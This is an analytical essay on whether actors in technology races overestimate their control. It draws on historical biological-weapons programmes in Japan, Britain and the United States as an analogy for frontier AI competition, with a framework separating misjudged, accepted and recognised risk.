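# Do Actors Racing for Strategic Technology Overestimate Their Ability to Control It?

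## What overestimating control means, and how it can be tested

During the twentieth century, several states built biological and nuclear weapons because they believed an enemy was doing the same. Their leaders had to judge how well they could contain dangerous material, how much they knew about their own organisations, and whom the weapons would harm. A handful of companies now face comparable judgements about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. To test whether people in such competitions overestimate their control, outsiders can compare what leaders of the older programmes expected with what happened.

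An accident alone does not show that an actor overestimated its control. If the head of a weapons laboratory records a forecast of one escape of dangerous material in ten years, and one occurs, the forecast was right, even though people may have died and perhaps the laboratory should never have opened.

A single event is weak evidence of how well a laboratory controls its risks. If one laboratory has a true 10 per cent chance of an escape each year and another has a 1 per cent chance, the first has a 65 per cent chance of at least one escape over ten years (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and the second just under 10 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰). An escape within the decade is therefore about seven times as likely at the more dangerous laboratory. That counts against a director who promised one escape in a century, but the director could have been right and unlucky. A decade without an escape is even weaker evidence,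 since the dangerous laboratory will have one about 35 per cent of the time, and its director will probably credit good management. Repeated accidents are much stronger evidence. At a true rate of 1 per cent a year, escapes in three or more years out of ten would happen in fewer than one decade in five thousand.

### Containment, command and consequences

Control over a dangerous technology has three parts, and a programme can be good at one and bad at another. One is containment, which means using barriers, procedures and distance to keep a hazard where it belongs. If a worker catches an infection from material handled at work, containment has failed, even if the infection spreads no further. In an open-air trial, where staff release a disease agent or a stand-in for it outdoors, containment depends mostly on distance and weather.

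Command means knowing what one's organisation and technology are doing, and being able to stop them. Dictators can lack it. Cross and Carus (2025) note in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* that the SS pursued offensive biological weapons against Hitler's explicit orders, and it is unclear whether Mussolini knew of Italy's programme when it began. With AI, actors also have to command the technology itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, treat the loss of human control to far more intelligent systems as a danger that earlier arms races did not have.

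The last part is predicting consequences, especially who will be affected. A state might guard its stocks perfectly, and every employee might obey, but it could still be wrong about where a disease will spread after soldiers deliberately release it.

### Misjudged, accepted and recognised risk

When something goes wrong, the people in charge may have misjudged the risk, accepted it or recognised it. Overestimating control means misjudging the risk, by putting the danger lower than the available evidence warrants. A plant director does this by telling the ministry that a leak is practically impossible despite having three reports of failing seals. A general accepts a risk by reading that a test has a one in twenty chance of harming a nearby village, believing the figure, and ordering the test anyway because the enemy seems to be a year ahead. A minister who reads the same estimate and postpones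 the test until the villagers have moved away has recognised the risk.

Accepting a risk can be morally worse than misjudging it, particularly when the risk falls on other people, but the two problems need different remedies. Better information might have changed the plant director's mind. The general already had the information and needed a reason to act differently, or someone with the power to refuse.

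Whether evidence counts as "available" also depends on who had it and why others did not. If engineers knew of a fault and the minister did not, the minister may have had bad luck with subordinates. But a minister who punishes people for reporting bad news has made the evidence unavailable, and the resulting ignorance is a failure of command.

The Trinity test of 1945, the first atomic test, is a hard case to classify. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), the Manhattan Project (the American effort to build the bomb) accepted a small risk that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Several of its scientists later believed that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had largely driven the project's lack of caution. If they were right, the project recognised the physical danger but overestimated its rivals. That is a different mistake from overestimating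 one's control, although it can lead to the same accident.

### Biological weapons and the treaties against them

Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm people, animals or plants. An offensive programme is a state effort to produce such weapons for use, rather than to develop vaccines, detection or other defences. Nobody has a firm count of these programmes. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy organisation, estimates that 12 or more countries have had one, while Cross and Carus estimate about two dozen since 1900, with at most ten active at once, in the late 1970s. Most employed fewer than 100 people and never had an effective weapon. By their account, only the United States and the Soviet Union developed ways to spread biological agents on a large scale, and only Japan used such weapons extensively in war, against China.

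The outline below of the four programmes that matter most follows Grunden and Tuovinen (2025), in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The Soviet staff numbers come instead from Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*.

| State | Beginning | Scale | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1932 | About 3,000 staff at the main complex, near Harbin in occupied China | Defeat in 1945 |
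| Britain | 1936, with a more offensive purpose from 1939 | A modest research facility at Porton Down, in Wiltshire | Announcement in 1959 that offensive research would stop |
| United States | 1943 | About 4,000 staff at Camp Detrick, Maryland | President Nixon's renunciation in 1969 |
| Soviet Union | 1920s | About 65,000 staff at 40 to 50 facilities | President Yeltsin's declaration in 1992 that it was over |

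Germany, the country the Allies feared most, had only a small and scattered effort. Cross and Carus report that the US government still listed Russia in April 2025 as having an offensive programme.

Governments signed the Geneva Protocol in June 1925, and it came into force in February 1928. It banned the use of biological weapons in war but left states free to research, make and keep them. Several states also reserved a right to retaliate, which, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, made the Protocol only a no-first-use agreement. Japan ratified it only in 1970 and the United States only in 1975.

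The Biological Weapons Convention also prohibited development, production and stockpiling. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 1971 by 110 votes to none with one abstention, according to the international lawyer Tuzmukhamedov. States began signing in April 1972, and the treaty came into force in March 1975. It now has 187 parties, according to UNODA's *About the Biological Weapons Convention*.

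The Biological Weapons Convention lacks mandatory verification, so no inspectorate has had a standing right to look inside a suspect laboratory. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that attempts to add verification have failed for political and technical reasons. Talks continue, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists compliance and verification among seven subjects on which a working group is due to report to a review conference in 2027. The group had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session.

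The gap mattered almost at once. Nixon ended the American offensive programme on 25 November 1969. The National Defense University's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that the Soviet government decided to do essentially the opposite at about the same time. In 1973, a year after signing the Convention, the Soviet government founded Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that carried out much of its secret weapons work.

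### Races, and rivals who are not running

An actor is racing if it develops a technology faster, or accepts more risk, because it believes a rival may develop it first. An actor can therefore be racing even if the rival is doing nothing.

Political scientists usually define an arms race more strictly. One state arms itself for safety, its neighbours feel threatened and arm in turn, and each side interprets the other's precautions as preparation for attack. Cross and Carus doubt that biological weapons ever fitted this pattern. Past arms races involved battleships, bombers and missiles, which rivals could see and count. Biological programmes were secret and looked much like ordinary medical research from outside, and neither side could measure whether it had caught up. Grunden and Tuovinen nonetheless describe an American and Soviet "biological warfare arms race" during the Cold War.

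The wider definition accommodates both views, but it does not answer Cross and Carus's second objection, that fear of a rival may be an excuse. In most cases, they write, nobody knows precisely why a state began its programme, and much of the pressure often came from scientific advisers who had only vague notions of military usefulness. In the American case, they think officials accepted poorly sourced reports about Germany to justify a programme they already wanted. The official American account, *Activities of the United States in the Field of Biological Warfare*, acknowledges that the evidence of foreign work rested largely on rumour, but says that by 1941 there was enough of it to make the responsible authorities take the danger very seriously. Both descriptions could be true of different people in the same government. Calling a programme a race therefore requires some sign that belief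 in a rival changed how fast or how cautiously it proceeded.

Some rivals in supposed arms races were hardly competing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) gives two American examples. Most of the scientists who argued for the Manhattan Project did so because they feared a Nazi atomic bomb, but in June 1942 Hitler had decided against an all-out effort because his advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years and come too late for the war. In the late 1950s, American experts believed the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles, but a 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty.

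Competitors sometimes overestimate each other and sometimes underestimate each other. Cross and Carus write that Allied intelligence in the Second World War overrated German biological weapons work but seems to have had no idea of the extent of Japan's, and that American intelligence later grossly underestimated the Soviet programme.

Whether rivals are actually racing is an open question again with AI. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that matches capable humans at most mental work. Rendall and colleagues quote the recommendation, but judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing" to superintelligence, the stage beyond that. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a race between the two countries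 largely a fiction and says the real race is among companies, most of them headquartered in the United States. If he is right, the companies are racing by any definition, but the two governments may be racing only to the extent that they believe they are.

### Evidence of what leaders believed

An accident proves little about whether leaders overestimated their control, so better evidence is what they wrote, built and paid for before anything went wrong. Forecasts are the most useful, especially numerical ones, because they can be checked against later events. Public reassurances are much weaker evidence, because a minister who calls a plant perfectly safe may be trying to calm people who live nearby and may believe something else.

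Decisions about where to build dangerous facilities are harder to fake. A government that builds a dangerous plant beside a housing estate either thinks a leak is unlikely or cares little about the residents, and other documents may show which. A remote site is more ambiguous. Grunden and Tuovinen write that the Soviet Union placed test grounds in isolated areas, such as an island in a lake, "for greater secrecy and safety", but we can't infer from the choice of an island how much each motive mattered.

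Safety margins show how far people trusted their own calculations. If the staff expect debris to fall within ten kilometres and the commander clears the area out to twelve, the commander trusts their estimate a good deal. Emergency plans also show what leaders thought could go wrong. Leaders who stock medicine for the town around a plant, and tell the nearest hospital what to look for, evidently think something could escape. The absence of a plan is harder to interpret in a secret programme, because warning the hospital would reveal the plant.

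Another test is how leaders respond to the first warning. Before a barrier fails, a leader can be honestly wrong about it, but one who has seen it fail and changes nothing has a much weaker excuse. After wartime trials contaminated Gruinard Island in Scotland, Britain moved later trials to the open sea, ostensibly to avoid contamination on that scale again, according to Grunden and Tuovinen. The move suggests that officials had recognised a danger to land. But they went on releasing live agents, and the move alone doesn't show whether they accepted any remaining danger at sea or misjudged it.

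### Where the evidence misleads

A fair test avoids hindsight, the most familiar mistake, by judging decisions only on what people knew at the time or could have learned by asking. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, despite its warnings about imaginary races, holds that the scientists were "surely right" to press for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. The Manhattan Project is easy to call a blunder only now that we know Germany had no serious bomb project. The test should also be repeated at each later date, because a decision that was reasonable in 1942 may not have been reasonable two years later.

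Secrecy also distorts the record. Carus (2017) explains in *A Short History of Biological Warfare* that much about biological warfare remains unknown because officials destroyed records or still keep them classified, or because no scholar has done the work. According to Cross and Carus, only the United States and Egypt ever publicly disclosed a biological weapons capability while they had one. Some of the missing files surely describe accidents, but the files would also cover uneventful years, cancelled tests and leaks that a second barrier caught. Without that information, nobody can work out an accident rate, and rates from civilian laboratories are only a rough substitute.

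For the Soviet programme, historians have relied heavily on people who left it. Smithson writes that no high-level defector got out until 1989, and that the system gave most insiders only a partial view. It had four levels of secrecy. At the second, scientists were told that their research was only for defence against an aggressive American programme, and at the third they learned that it was offensive. Few knew everything that went on even in their own institute. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, was one of the handful with access to the whole programme, which makes his account valuable but hard to check. Defectors have reasons to promote themselves and blame old colleagues, and memory is unreliable. Smithson's interviews with more than a hundred Soviet weapons scientists help, since a claim that several of them made independently deserves more trust. The secrecy is also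 evidence about command, because it left hardly anyone able to see the whole programme and so to know how safe it was.

Finally, the famous cases are famous because they went wrong, so a collection of them will make almost any group of leaders look overconfident. Some of the stories are also false. *The History of Biological Weapons Use* (Carus, 2015) found that some supposed uses of biological weapons never took place or have little evidence behind them. The best protection is to follow a programme through its whole life, including any decisions to stop.

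### Three questions for every case

Weapons programmes and AI companies differ in almost everything except the competition, so a comparison needs the same questions each time.

1. What did competition do to safety culture, that is, to whether people reported problems, whether work stopped for them, and who could stop it?
2. How well did containment work, over the whole period and not only on its worst day?
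3. How did leaders judge their own control, including their command of the organisation and their predictions of who would be harmed?

A poor answer to the first or second question does not by itself show that leaders overestimated their control, because they may have known how bad things were and carried on. They overestimated it only if their own estimate was more optimistic than justified by the evidence they had or could have obtained. To blame the race, one must also show that fear of a rival contributed to the error, since a secret programme with no real competitor can misjudge its risks without that fear. Why fear of a rival would contribute is a question for formal models and the psychology of overconfidence.

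## Japan and Britain, 1940 to 1962: disease agents released outdoors

From 1940 the Japanese army attacked Chinese cities with disease, and in 1942 Britain began testing anthrax on a Scottish island. Both countries relied on distance, weather and planning to control whom the agents would reach, but in both cases the agents also reached unintended victims.

### The Zhejiang campaign, 1942

In 1932 Ishii Shiro, an army doctor, persuaded his superiors to take up biological weapons. He argued that governments would not have banned such weapons unless they had real potential, and that Japan would fall behind other countries if it held back, according to Grunden and Tuovinen's history. By the end of 1939 his network of units had a staff of 10,045, according to the historian of science Tsuneishi in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (2005). Its researchers experimented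 on prisoners, and about 3,000 people are thought to have died at the main complex near Harbin.

Ishii had promised a weapon that would start epidemics among the enemy, but its first uses gave little evidence that it worked. During a border war with the Soviet Union in 1939, his group contaminated a river where Soviet troops drew water. Tsuneishi thinks that few Soviet soldiers fell ill, and that the group knew the method was poor but wanted to try it in combat. At least one Japanese soldier caught typhoid while handling the material and died. Grunden and Tuovinen write that the army still found the results encouraging enough to set up more units.

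In October 1940 the Japanese army attacked the city of Ningbo with plague and killed 106 people, whom two local researchers later identified by name. Tsuneishi still calls the attack a military failure, because Ishii's group had expected the disease to spread quickly through a crowded city, but a quarantine slowed it. An attack on Jinhua the next month caused no outbreak. In February 1941 Ishii told a senior medical officer that spreading disease deliberately was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought".

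Ishii's correction of his own forecast was frank, but it covered only one kind of error. He had learned that an epidemic might not start, which gave him no particular reason to worry about one starting among his own side's troops.

In April 1942 Japan launched a campaign in Zhejiang, a province in eastern China, where Ishii's units spread disease, mainly cholera, on a much larger scale than before. Japanese troops then overran some of the contaminated ground. Historians commonly say that more than 10,000 of these troops became casualties and more than 1,700 died.

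Both figures come from a Japanese medic whom American forces captured at the end of 1944 and whose interrogation report Tsuneishi quotes. The medic said he had seen statistics at the Nanjing headquarters of the water purification department, the biological units' cover name, showing more than 1,700 dead. He gives no source for the 10,000 in the quoted passage. He thought the true number of deaths was considerably higher, because staff commonly understated unpleasant figures.

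As a medic, the prisoner could well have seen such statistics, and he had no obvious motive to lie about them. But he was recalling them from memory more than two years later, and the statistics themselves have not been found. EBSCO's *Unit 731*, a reference article, puts the number of infected soldiers at only "more than one thousand". Cholera and dysentery also break out naturally in armies, so some of the men might have fallen ill anyway. Grunden and Tuovinen raise the same difficulty about the alleged Soviet use of tularaemia, another bacterial disease, at Stalingrad, where it was also occurring naturally. It seems safe to say only that a large number of Japanese soldiers, probably a thousand or more, fell ill after entering areas that their own army had attacked.

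The army's reaction is better evidence that something had gone badly wrong. Tsuneishi writes that the general staff lost all confidence in biological weapons after Zhejiang, but it did not abandon them. It wanted a way to attack without endangering Japanese troops, and Ishii's organisation spent the next two years developing a new bomb, finishing it by the end of 1944. Preparations to use it were growing when the war ended. Tsuneishi adds that the only way to prevent another such disaster was better communication among the troops, which suggests that units had advanced without knowing what lay ahead.

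The army therefore misjudged the risk. Once the agents were on the ground, containment meant keeping soldiers away, and command failed to do that. The losses destroyed the general staff's confidence, which would hardly have happened if it had expected and accepted losses on anything like this scale. The typhoid death in 1939 had also given the staff some warning that the agents could kill Japanese soldiers.

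Competition explains less, because although fear of falling behind helped Ishii start his programme, there is no sign that it hurried the Zhejiang attacks, and China had no comparable weapon. A large organisation with ten years of support and few successes may have become reckless without a rival. If its staff habitually understated bad figures, its superiors would also have had trouble learning how reckless it was.

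The general staff was concerned for its own troops. Grunden and Tuovinen estimate that Japanese biological warfare caused tens to hundreds of thousands of casualties, most of them civilians. The army meant to harm these people, so they were not victims of a loss of control.

### Gruinard Island, 1942 to 1990

Britain started its programme because it feared Germany and did not know whether biological weapons would work. In Hansard (1959), the official record of Parliament, the Minister of Supply recalled that at the start of the war people generally thought they would not. But nobody could be sure without experiments, and the government needed the results to assess the threat and prepare a defence.

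The British government requisitioned Gruinard, a small island off the north-west coast of Scotland, in 1942. A team under the bacteriologist Paul Fildes exposed sheep to anthrax there, and all of them died. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *`Anthrax' Island*, the researchers destroyed the carcasses with explosives and assumed that any spores on the wind would fall harmlessly into the sea.

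At least three of the sheep carcasses washed up on the mainland in September 1942, and two of them drifted out again, according to smothpubs (2013), a history blog that draws on an Agriculture Ministry file kept secret until 1999. The ministry learned of a problem only at the end of February 1943, when A. C. Urquhart, the divisional inspector for animal health, reported that a heifer had died of suspected anthrax. Fildes supposed that winter storms had disturbed the pit where his team had buried the sheep, but that could not explain the carcasses that came ashore in September. The Christian Science Monitor reported that it was still unclear whether the disease had crossed in a carcass or on the wind.

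The reported losses vary widely, partly because some figures include deaths that were not attributed to anthrax. In 2002 a defence minister said that seven cattle, two horses, three cats and 30 to 50 sheep had died on the nearby mainland between September 1942 and March 1943. He added that the Agriculture Ministry had attributed only two of those deaths to anthrax. Hansard (1968) gives three cases that could reasonably be attributed to Gruinard, all in cattle in 1943. The counts of two and three may well agree, because Urquhart found anthrax in another heifer in September 1943, after the period the minister described. These reports mention no human cases.

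Secrecy made the response to the outbreak worse. Fildes would not send a party to search the mainland beaches, because "the whole thing would get out". He suggested that local people might collect dead animals and birds and send them to Porton Down. People who had not heard about the anthrax would then have handled carcasses that might carry it.

A security officer named Fish supplied the cover story that the infection came from a sheep off a Greek ship. Britain would pay the farmers a little over £300 and present the sum as a charge on the Greek government, which the two allies could settle after the war. Fish said the aim was to stop news of the experiments from reaching Germany. Fildes called this an "ingenious solution", but the Treasury rejected it. Agriculture officials thought the government did owe compensation, since its own agents' carelessness was probably the cause, but they wanted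 to avoid saying so. According to smothpubs, the government decided to send a Scottish Office representative to visit each crofter with money from the Ministry of Supply and get a receipt in full settlement. The owner of the second heifer claimed in October 1943 and waited until the following July for a letter saying that he was receiving a payment but not compensation. In 1968 the Ministry of Defence said it could find no record of any compensation.

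Urquhart had been blunter than anyone in London. He wrote in April 1943 that the island was "too close", even though "you may get away with it this time".

The team had fairly little excuse for misjudging the danger to the mainland, since anyone could see that the coast was near and that a dead sheep might float to it. Their failure to foresee the lasting contamination of the soil is more forgivable. According to an expert quoted in Popular Science, there were few studies, if any, of how long the spores persist in soil. Fildes and his colleagues could have waited for such studies, but they believed that Germany might already be ahead. The German effort was in fact small and scattered, as the last section explained. There is no evidence that the race led them to choose an island so near the shore. The race's clearest effect came afterwards, when fear of informing Germany stopped Fildes from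 looking for more carcasses.

Officials did learn from the trials on Gruinard, which ended in 1943. Fildes told the Agriculture Ministry that any further work would take place with Canada and the United States. The ministry kept watching for new cases and arranged vaccination. Keeping people off the island also seems to have worked, since the 1968 count includes no case after 1943 attributed to it.

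In June 1945 Fildes told a Cabinet subcommittee that Gruinard would be unfit for normal use for at least 30 years, and that he had "no idea how to clean the island up". In 1966 Porton's director of microbiological research thought that decontamination would take a century. Workers decontaminated the island in 1986, and the Ministry of Defence declared it free of anthrax in 1990. Fildes's minimum was right, and the later forecast was much too pessimistic. Both men made these cautious forecasts when they knew the island was contaminated, so the forecasts are little evidence of how confident Fildes had been before the trials. Gruinard was also fairly easy to clean, because it covers only about two square kilometres and had only one agent in the soil. The foreword to *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) describes the task at the Soviet test site in the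 Aral Sea as vastly greater.

### The *Carella*, 1952

After the war the Soviet Union replaced Germany as the rival, and Britain's Air Staff wanted a biological bomb by 1955. Britain ran five series of trials at sea between 1948 and 1955, and the United States ran its own open-air trials. Testing at sea avoided contaminating another island, but ships could sail into the test area.

The second series, Operation Cauldron, took place off the Isle of Lewis in 1952. In June the authorities posted a notice at Stornoway harbour warning fishermen away from a danger area. But in July the Minister of Supply, Duncan Sandys, told Parliament only that Porton did chemical and microbiological research. He refused to say how many people worked there or what it cost (Hansard, 1952).

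smothpubs' *More on 2012 anniversaries* (2012) reconstructs the last day from the Admiralty's file. At 19.01 on 15 September the captain of HMS *Ben Lomond*, the ship running the trial, saw a trawler come round the headland. She was the *Carella*, on her way home from Iceland to Fleetwood in Lancashire. The captain reckoned that nothing dangerous could reach her for fifteen minutes, which he thought ample time to make her change course. At 19.02 he ordered the trial to begin, and his crew released plague bacteria. The trawler sailed on into the danger area despite frantic signals.

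The captain may have been right about the fifteen minutes, but he wrongly assumed that a ship he could see but did not command would do as he wanted. If he had waited for the ship to turn before giving the order, he would have lost at most one trial.

Nothing suggests that the captain was thinking about the Soviet Union. A naval officer's widow remembered frequent delays while the ships waited for the right wind, according to a 1985 press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. The Admiralty decided that the captain had made an "error of judgment". Someone more sympathetic compared him to a man trying to fit in the last shoot of the day while the barometer was falling. A deadline and a change in the weather can make people hurry even without pressure from a rival.

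The officials in London faced a different decision, since they knew that the crew might have breathed in plague. They first considered ignoring the incident, then chose to watch the crew in secret, because proper medical advice would have revealed what the doctors were looking for and therefore the nature of the trials. The trawler's owners agreed to report her movements, and officials obtained details of the crew by pretending to worry that the men had seen secret weapons.

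The *Carella* reached Fleetwood on 17 September, then left for the fishing grounds off Iceland. The warship HMS *Zambesi* had orders to give medical help if anyone fell ill and to keep the trawler out of foreign ports. Another warship, HMS *Truelove*, was to stay within 50 miles of the trawler's estimated position on the way back and listen to its signals. The watch ended at 19.00 on 6 October, three weeks after the release, and apparently nobody had fallen ill.

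The plan depended on the fishermen recognising that they needed help. Papers Past's *‘Trawler steamed through poisonous gas’*, another press report from 1985, says that this form of plague takes about six days to incubate and kills within three or four more. A man who thought he had influenza might have been ill for a day or two before anyone called for a doctor, and the warship would then have had to reach him.

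The captain misjudged the risk, but the officials accepted it for men who had no say. They took it seriously enough to have a naval doctor ready, yet the Minister of Supply disclaimed any responsibility "beyond that of having manufactured and released the bacteria". As the title of Balmer (2004), *How does an accident become an experiment?*, suggests, officials watched the crew rather as if they were subjects in a trial they had never joined. The paper also argues that officials used secrecy to control the situation as well as to hide the work, creating further secrets that each helped to keep the fishermen from understanding their position.

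Ten days after the watch ended, the Admiralty ordered the ships' copies of the signals burned and required certificates of their destruction. It kept one complete file. The ships' logs also survived, and journalists had pieced together much of the story by 1985. *Britain tested biowarfare toxins in Caribbean* (Deseret News, 1996) reported that a file on the incident was still classified. Historians published detailed accounts only after that file was released, about fifty years after the event.

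Despite the burning, the Navy learned a practical lesson. When trials resumed in the same waters in 1953, the officer in charge worked from a hut on a pontoon, moored further out for a clear view to the north. smothpubs reports that two small freighters crossed the area that summer while danger signals were showing. No trial was in progress, so the Navy let them pass. A better lookout could spot such ships sooner, but the signals still did not reliably turn them away.

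### A death at Porton Down, 1962

By 1962 Britain had publicly given up offensive research, and Porton's Microbiological Research Establishment was studying plague for defence. Geoffrey Bacon, a 44-year-old scientist there, fell ill at the end of July and died three days later. Atkinson, Beadsworth and Dunning (2025), in *Cases of high consequence infectious diseases identified in the UK, 1962–2023*, record that he had not noticed any exposure. Doctors first treated him for a non-specific viral infection and took no special precautions to protect others. On the day he died, they diagnosed pneumonic plague, which attacks the lungs and can spread between people.

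War Office experts questioned Bacon before he died. He was fully coherent but could not explain how he had caught the disease, according to The Press's *Plague Death* (1962). He said he had taken the same precautions every day for more than 12 years.

Twelve safe years may have made those precautions look better than they were, but a single infection after so long does not show that they were bad. A War Office board of inquiry examined the death, and The National Archives holds its file, *Board of Inquiry into death of G A Bacon* (1962). Without evidence of earlier warnings, or of how the infection happened, it would be unfair to say that Porton had misjudged the risk. The slow diagnosis was a clearer weakness. Bacon worked at a laboratory that handled plague, yet when he had a fever, his doctors did not suspect plague until it was too late. If one of the *Carella*'s crew had fallen ill,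 a doctor would have had even less reason to suspect plague, because the crew had no idea that they might have been near it.

Once the authorities knew which disease Bacon had, they acted quickly and fairly openly. TIME's *Medicine* reported that they alerted health officers across southern England. They also gave antibiotics to Bacon's widow, his two daughters, a dozen friends from the laboratory and thirty hospital staff, and kept them under medical surveillance. Atkinson and colleagues list no further cases.

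The openness did not extend to the laboratory at Porton. In January 1963 the Minister of Defence answered "No, Sir" when an MP asked the government to end germ warfare research there and let health workers from all countries inspect it (Hansard, 1963).

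## The United States, 1943 to 1969: a programme ended partly over doubts about control

Bacon's death at Porton Down was a single infection with no known cause, whereas Camp Detrick, the US Army's main biological weapons laboratory, had hundreds of infections. The Army created a safety division there to study and prevent them. The American programme is therefore a good test of whether a state that thinks it is racing can still take safety seriously. It is also the best documented, because Congress investigated it and the government later released the papers in which officials debated ending it.

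Fear of rivals seems to have affected the programme's pace. In its history of the programme, the U.S. Army describes the Korean War of 1950 to 1953 as a period of expansion, and 1959 to 1962 as a period of expanded research, testing and readiness.

### Detrick's safety division

Arnold Wedum, a doctor and bacteriologist, ran health and safety at Detrick from the 1940s until 1969. Microbiologists at the time mostly relied on careful technique for safety, and tended to assume that a colleague who caught an infection had made a mistake. Wedum's staff sampled the air during routine laboratory work and found that many procedures released organisms even when nobody spilled anything, so a careful worker could breathe them in without noticing.

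Telling people to be careful does not make dangerous routine work safe, so Detrick put barriers between the workers and the material. The most protective barrier is a sealed cabinet that the worker reaches into through gloves fixed to its wall. Fans keep the air pressure inside lower than in the room, so air flows inwards through any small leak, and filters clean the air before it leaves. Detrick also vaccinated staff where it had a vaccine, and its doctors looked for a laboratory cause when someone fell ill.

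These methods spread beyond the Army. In 1955 safety staff from Detrick met colleagues from the production plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, and the test site at Dugway, Utah. The meetings became annual, later included civilian laboratories, and led to the American Biological Safety Association in 1984. G. Briggs Phillips, one of Wedum's colleagues, surveyed laboratories abroad. Blacksell, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the evidence for effective biosafety risk management in Coxiella burnetii research*, still use his findings from 65 laboratories in 18 countries. Much of modern biosafety, the practice of protecting people from the organisms that laboratories handle, began in a weapons programme.

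Competition did not prevent any of this work, and military budgets helped to pay for it. The Army also had selfish reasons to protect its staff, since scientists with long fevers could not work and an outbreak in the neighbouring town of Frederick would have attracted unwanted attention. Better equipment probably also let scientists attempt work they would otherwise have thought too dangerous.

### The infection record

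The usual figures for Detrick are 456 infections caught at work and three deaths between 1943 and 1969. *Biological Warfare* (Christopher, Cieslak and colleagues, 1997) gives these totals and lists another 48 infections, none fatal, at the programme's production and test sites. Anthrax killed a microbiologist in 1951 and an electrician in 1958, and a viral disease killed an animal caretaker in 1964.

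The total comes to about 17 infections a year. Christopher and colleagues put the rate at fewer than ten per million hours worked, which they say was lower than other laboratories reported. That is less than roughly one infection a year for every fifty full-time employees. The comparison with other laboratories is rough because Detrick's doctors were looking for infections and would have counted mild cases that a university might have attributed to influenza, which makes Detrick look worse. But if the hours include those of clerks and drivers, the rate understates the danger to the people who handled the agents.

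Detrick's safety record improved greatly for at least one disease. Burke (1977), in *Immunization against Tularemia*, studied tularaemia among the civilian laboratory staff in the 1950s and 1960s. After they began to receive a live vaccine, the more serious form fell from 5.7 to 0.27 cases per thousand employees a year. The form usually caught through the skin became milder but not much rarer.

A vaccine, however, protects people after containment has failed. If a vaccinated worker breathes in escaped bacteria and stays well, the infection record misses the escape. A fall in infections may therefore reflect better vaccines rather than fewer leaks. A Q fever outbreak in 1945 and 1946 at the National Institutes of Health, a civilian research centre, shows how misleading infection counts can be. Blacksell and colleagues report that 47 people caught the disease, including some who had visited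 the building only briefly. Nobody working in the Q fever laboratory fell ill, because almost all of them had already had the disease or were immune.

Investigators at Detrick, as elsewhere, often could not trace an infection to any accident. One would expect this if routine work was releasing organisms unnoticed, but without a known accident, investigators could not always tell which barrier had failed.

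Even so, the people in charge of indoor work do not seem to have overestimated their control. They counted infections, looked for causes and paid for new equipment. They also accepted that some employees would fall ill, and hundreds did.

### Bacteria over San Francisco

The military was much less careful outdoors. In September 1950 a Navy ship released bacteria off San Francisco to learn how an attack from the sea would affect a port. Officials chose a species that microbiologists generally considered harmless, and they did not tell residents. Over the following months, doctors at Stanford University's hospital in the city found infections with the same species in eleven patients. One of them, Edward Nevin, who was recovering from an operation, died. The doctors, who did not know about the trial, thought the infections unusual enough to describe in a medical journal in 1951.

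Whether the trial caused the illnesses is still disputed. The timing and the rarity of the infection suggest a link. But all eleven patients had undergone medical procedures that could have introduced the bacteria, and other hospitals in the city did not report the similar clusters one might expect if most of the population had breathed them in. Both explanations could be partly right, since bacteria from the trial might have reached the hospital and then entered patients during treatment. Nevin's family sued the government and lost. An appeals court upheld the result in 1983 because the law protected official policy decisions of this kind from such suits, which does not settle whether the trial caused the illnesses.

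The officials who approved the trial had reason to think the bacterium harmless, because most experts would have agreed. That belief was less reasonable once the Stanford doctors had published. In 1952 the Army consulted a small panel of scientists, who advised that the species caused illness so rarely that trials could continue, even over populated areas. But even a rare illness matters when many people are exposed. If the bacterium could make one person in a hundred thousand seriously ill, releasing it over a city of 800,000 would harm about eight people, most of them probably already sick or frail.

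The trials continued. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, quotes the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin on mock attacks in the New York subway and at Washington's National Airport, and on similar tests in California, Texas and Florida. Journalists revealed the San Francisco trial in 1976, and the Senate held hearings the next year. The Army then disclosed that it had run 239 open-air tests between 1949 and 1969, some with bacteria and others with inert material. George Connell, of the Centers for Disease Control, told the senators that any microorganism could cause trouble if enough of it reached the wrong person.

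At Detrick, doctors investigated when an employee had a fever. In the cities, the Army did not systematically follow the health of the people it had exposed, so it had little chance of discovering that it was wrong. It also gave the public less protection than it gave volunteers. Guillemin describes researchers exposing vaccinated soldiers to Q fever in the Utah desert. The soldiers were Seventh-day Adventists who had agreed to take part in medical research, and their doctors expected them to fall ill. San Franciscans were exposed to a much milder organism, but they had no protection and no choice.

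The Army thus misjudged the risk of the city trials, at least after 1951. It wanted to know how vulnerable American cities were because it feared the Soviet Union, but that fear does not explain why it failed to check on the residents afterwards. Checking would have delayed nothing, though it might have endangered secrecy.

### The sheep near Dugway

In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died or fell ill in and around Skull Valley, Utah, shortly after the Army tested a nerve agent from an aircraft at Dugway Proving Ground. The agent was a chemical rather than a biological weapon, so it could not multiply or spread from one animal to another. But the test relied on distance and weather for protection, as open-air biological trials did, and some of the sheep were more than 25 miles away.

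The Army at first denied responsibility. It later paid the main rancher several hundred thousand dollars, but still did not formally accept that its test had killed the animals. Waiting for laboratory results might have been reasonable if the Army had real doubts about the cause. Even so, its denials made later assurances about safety less believable, and many people judged chemical and biological weapons together.

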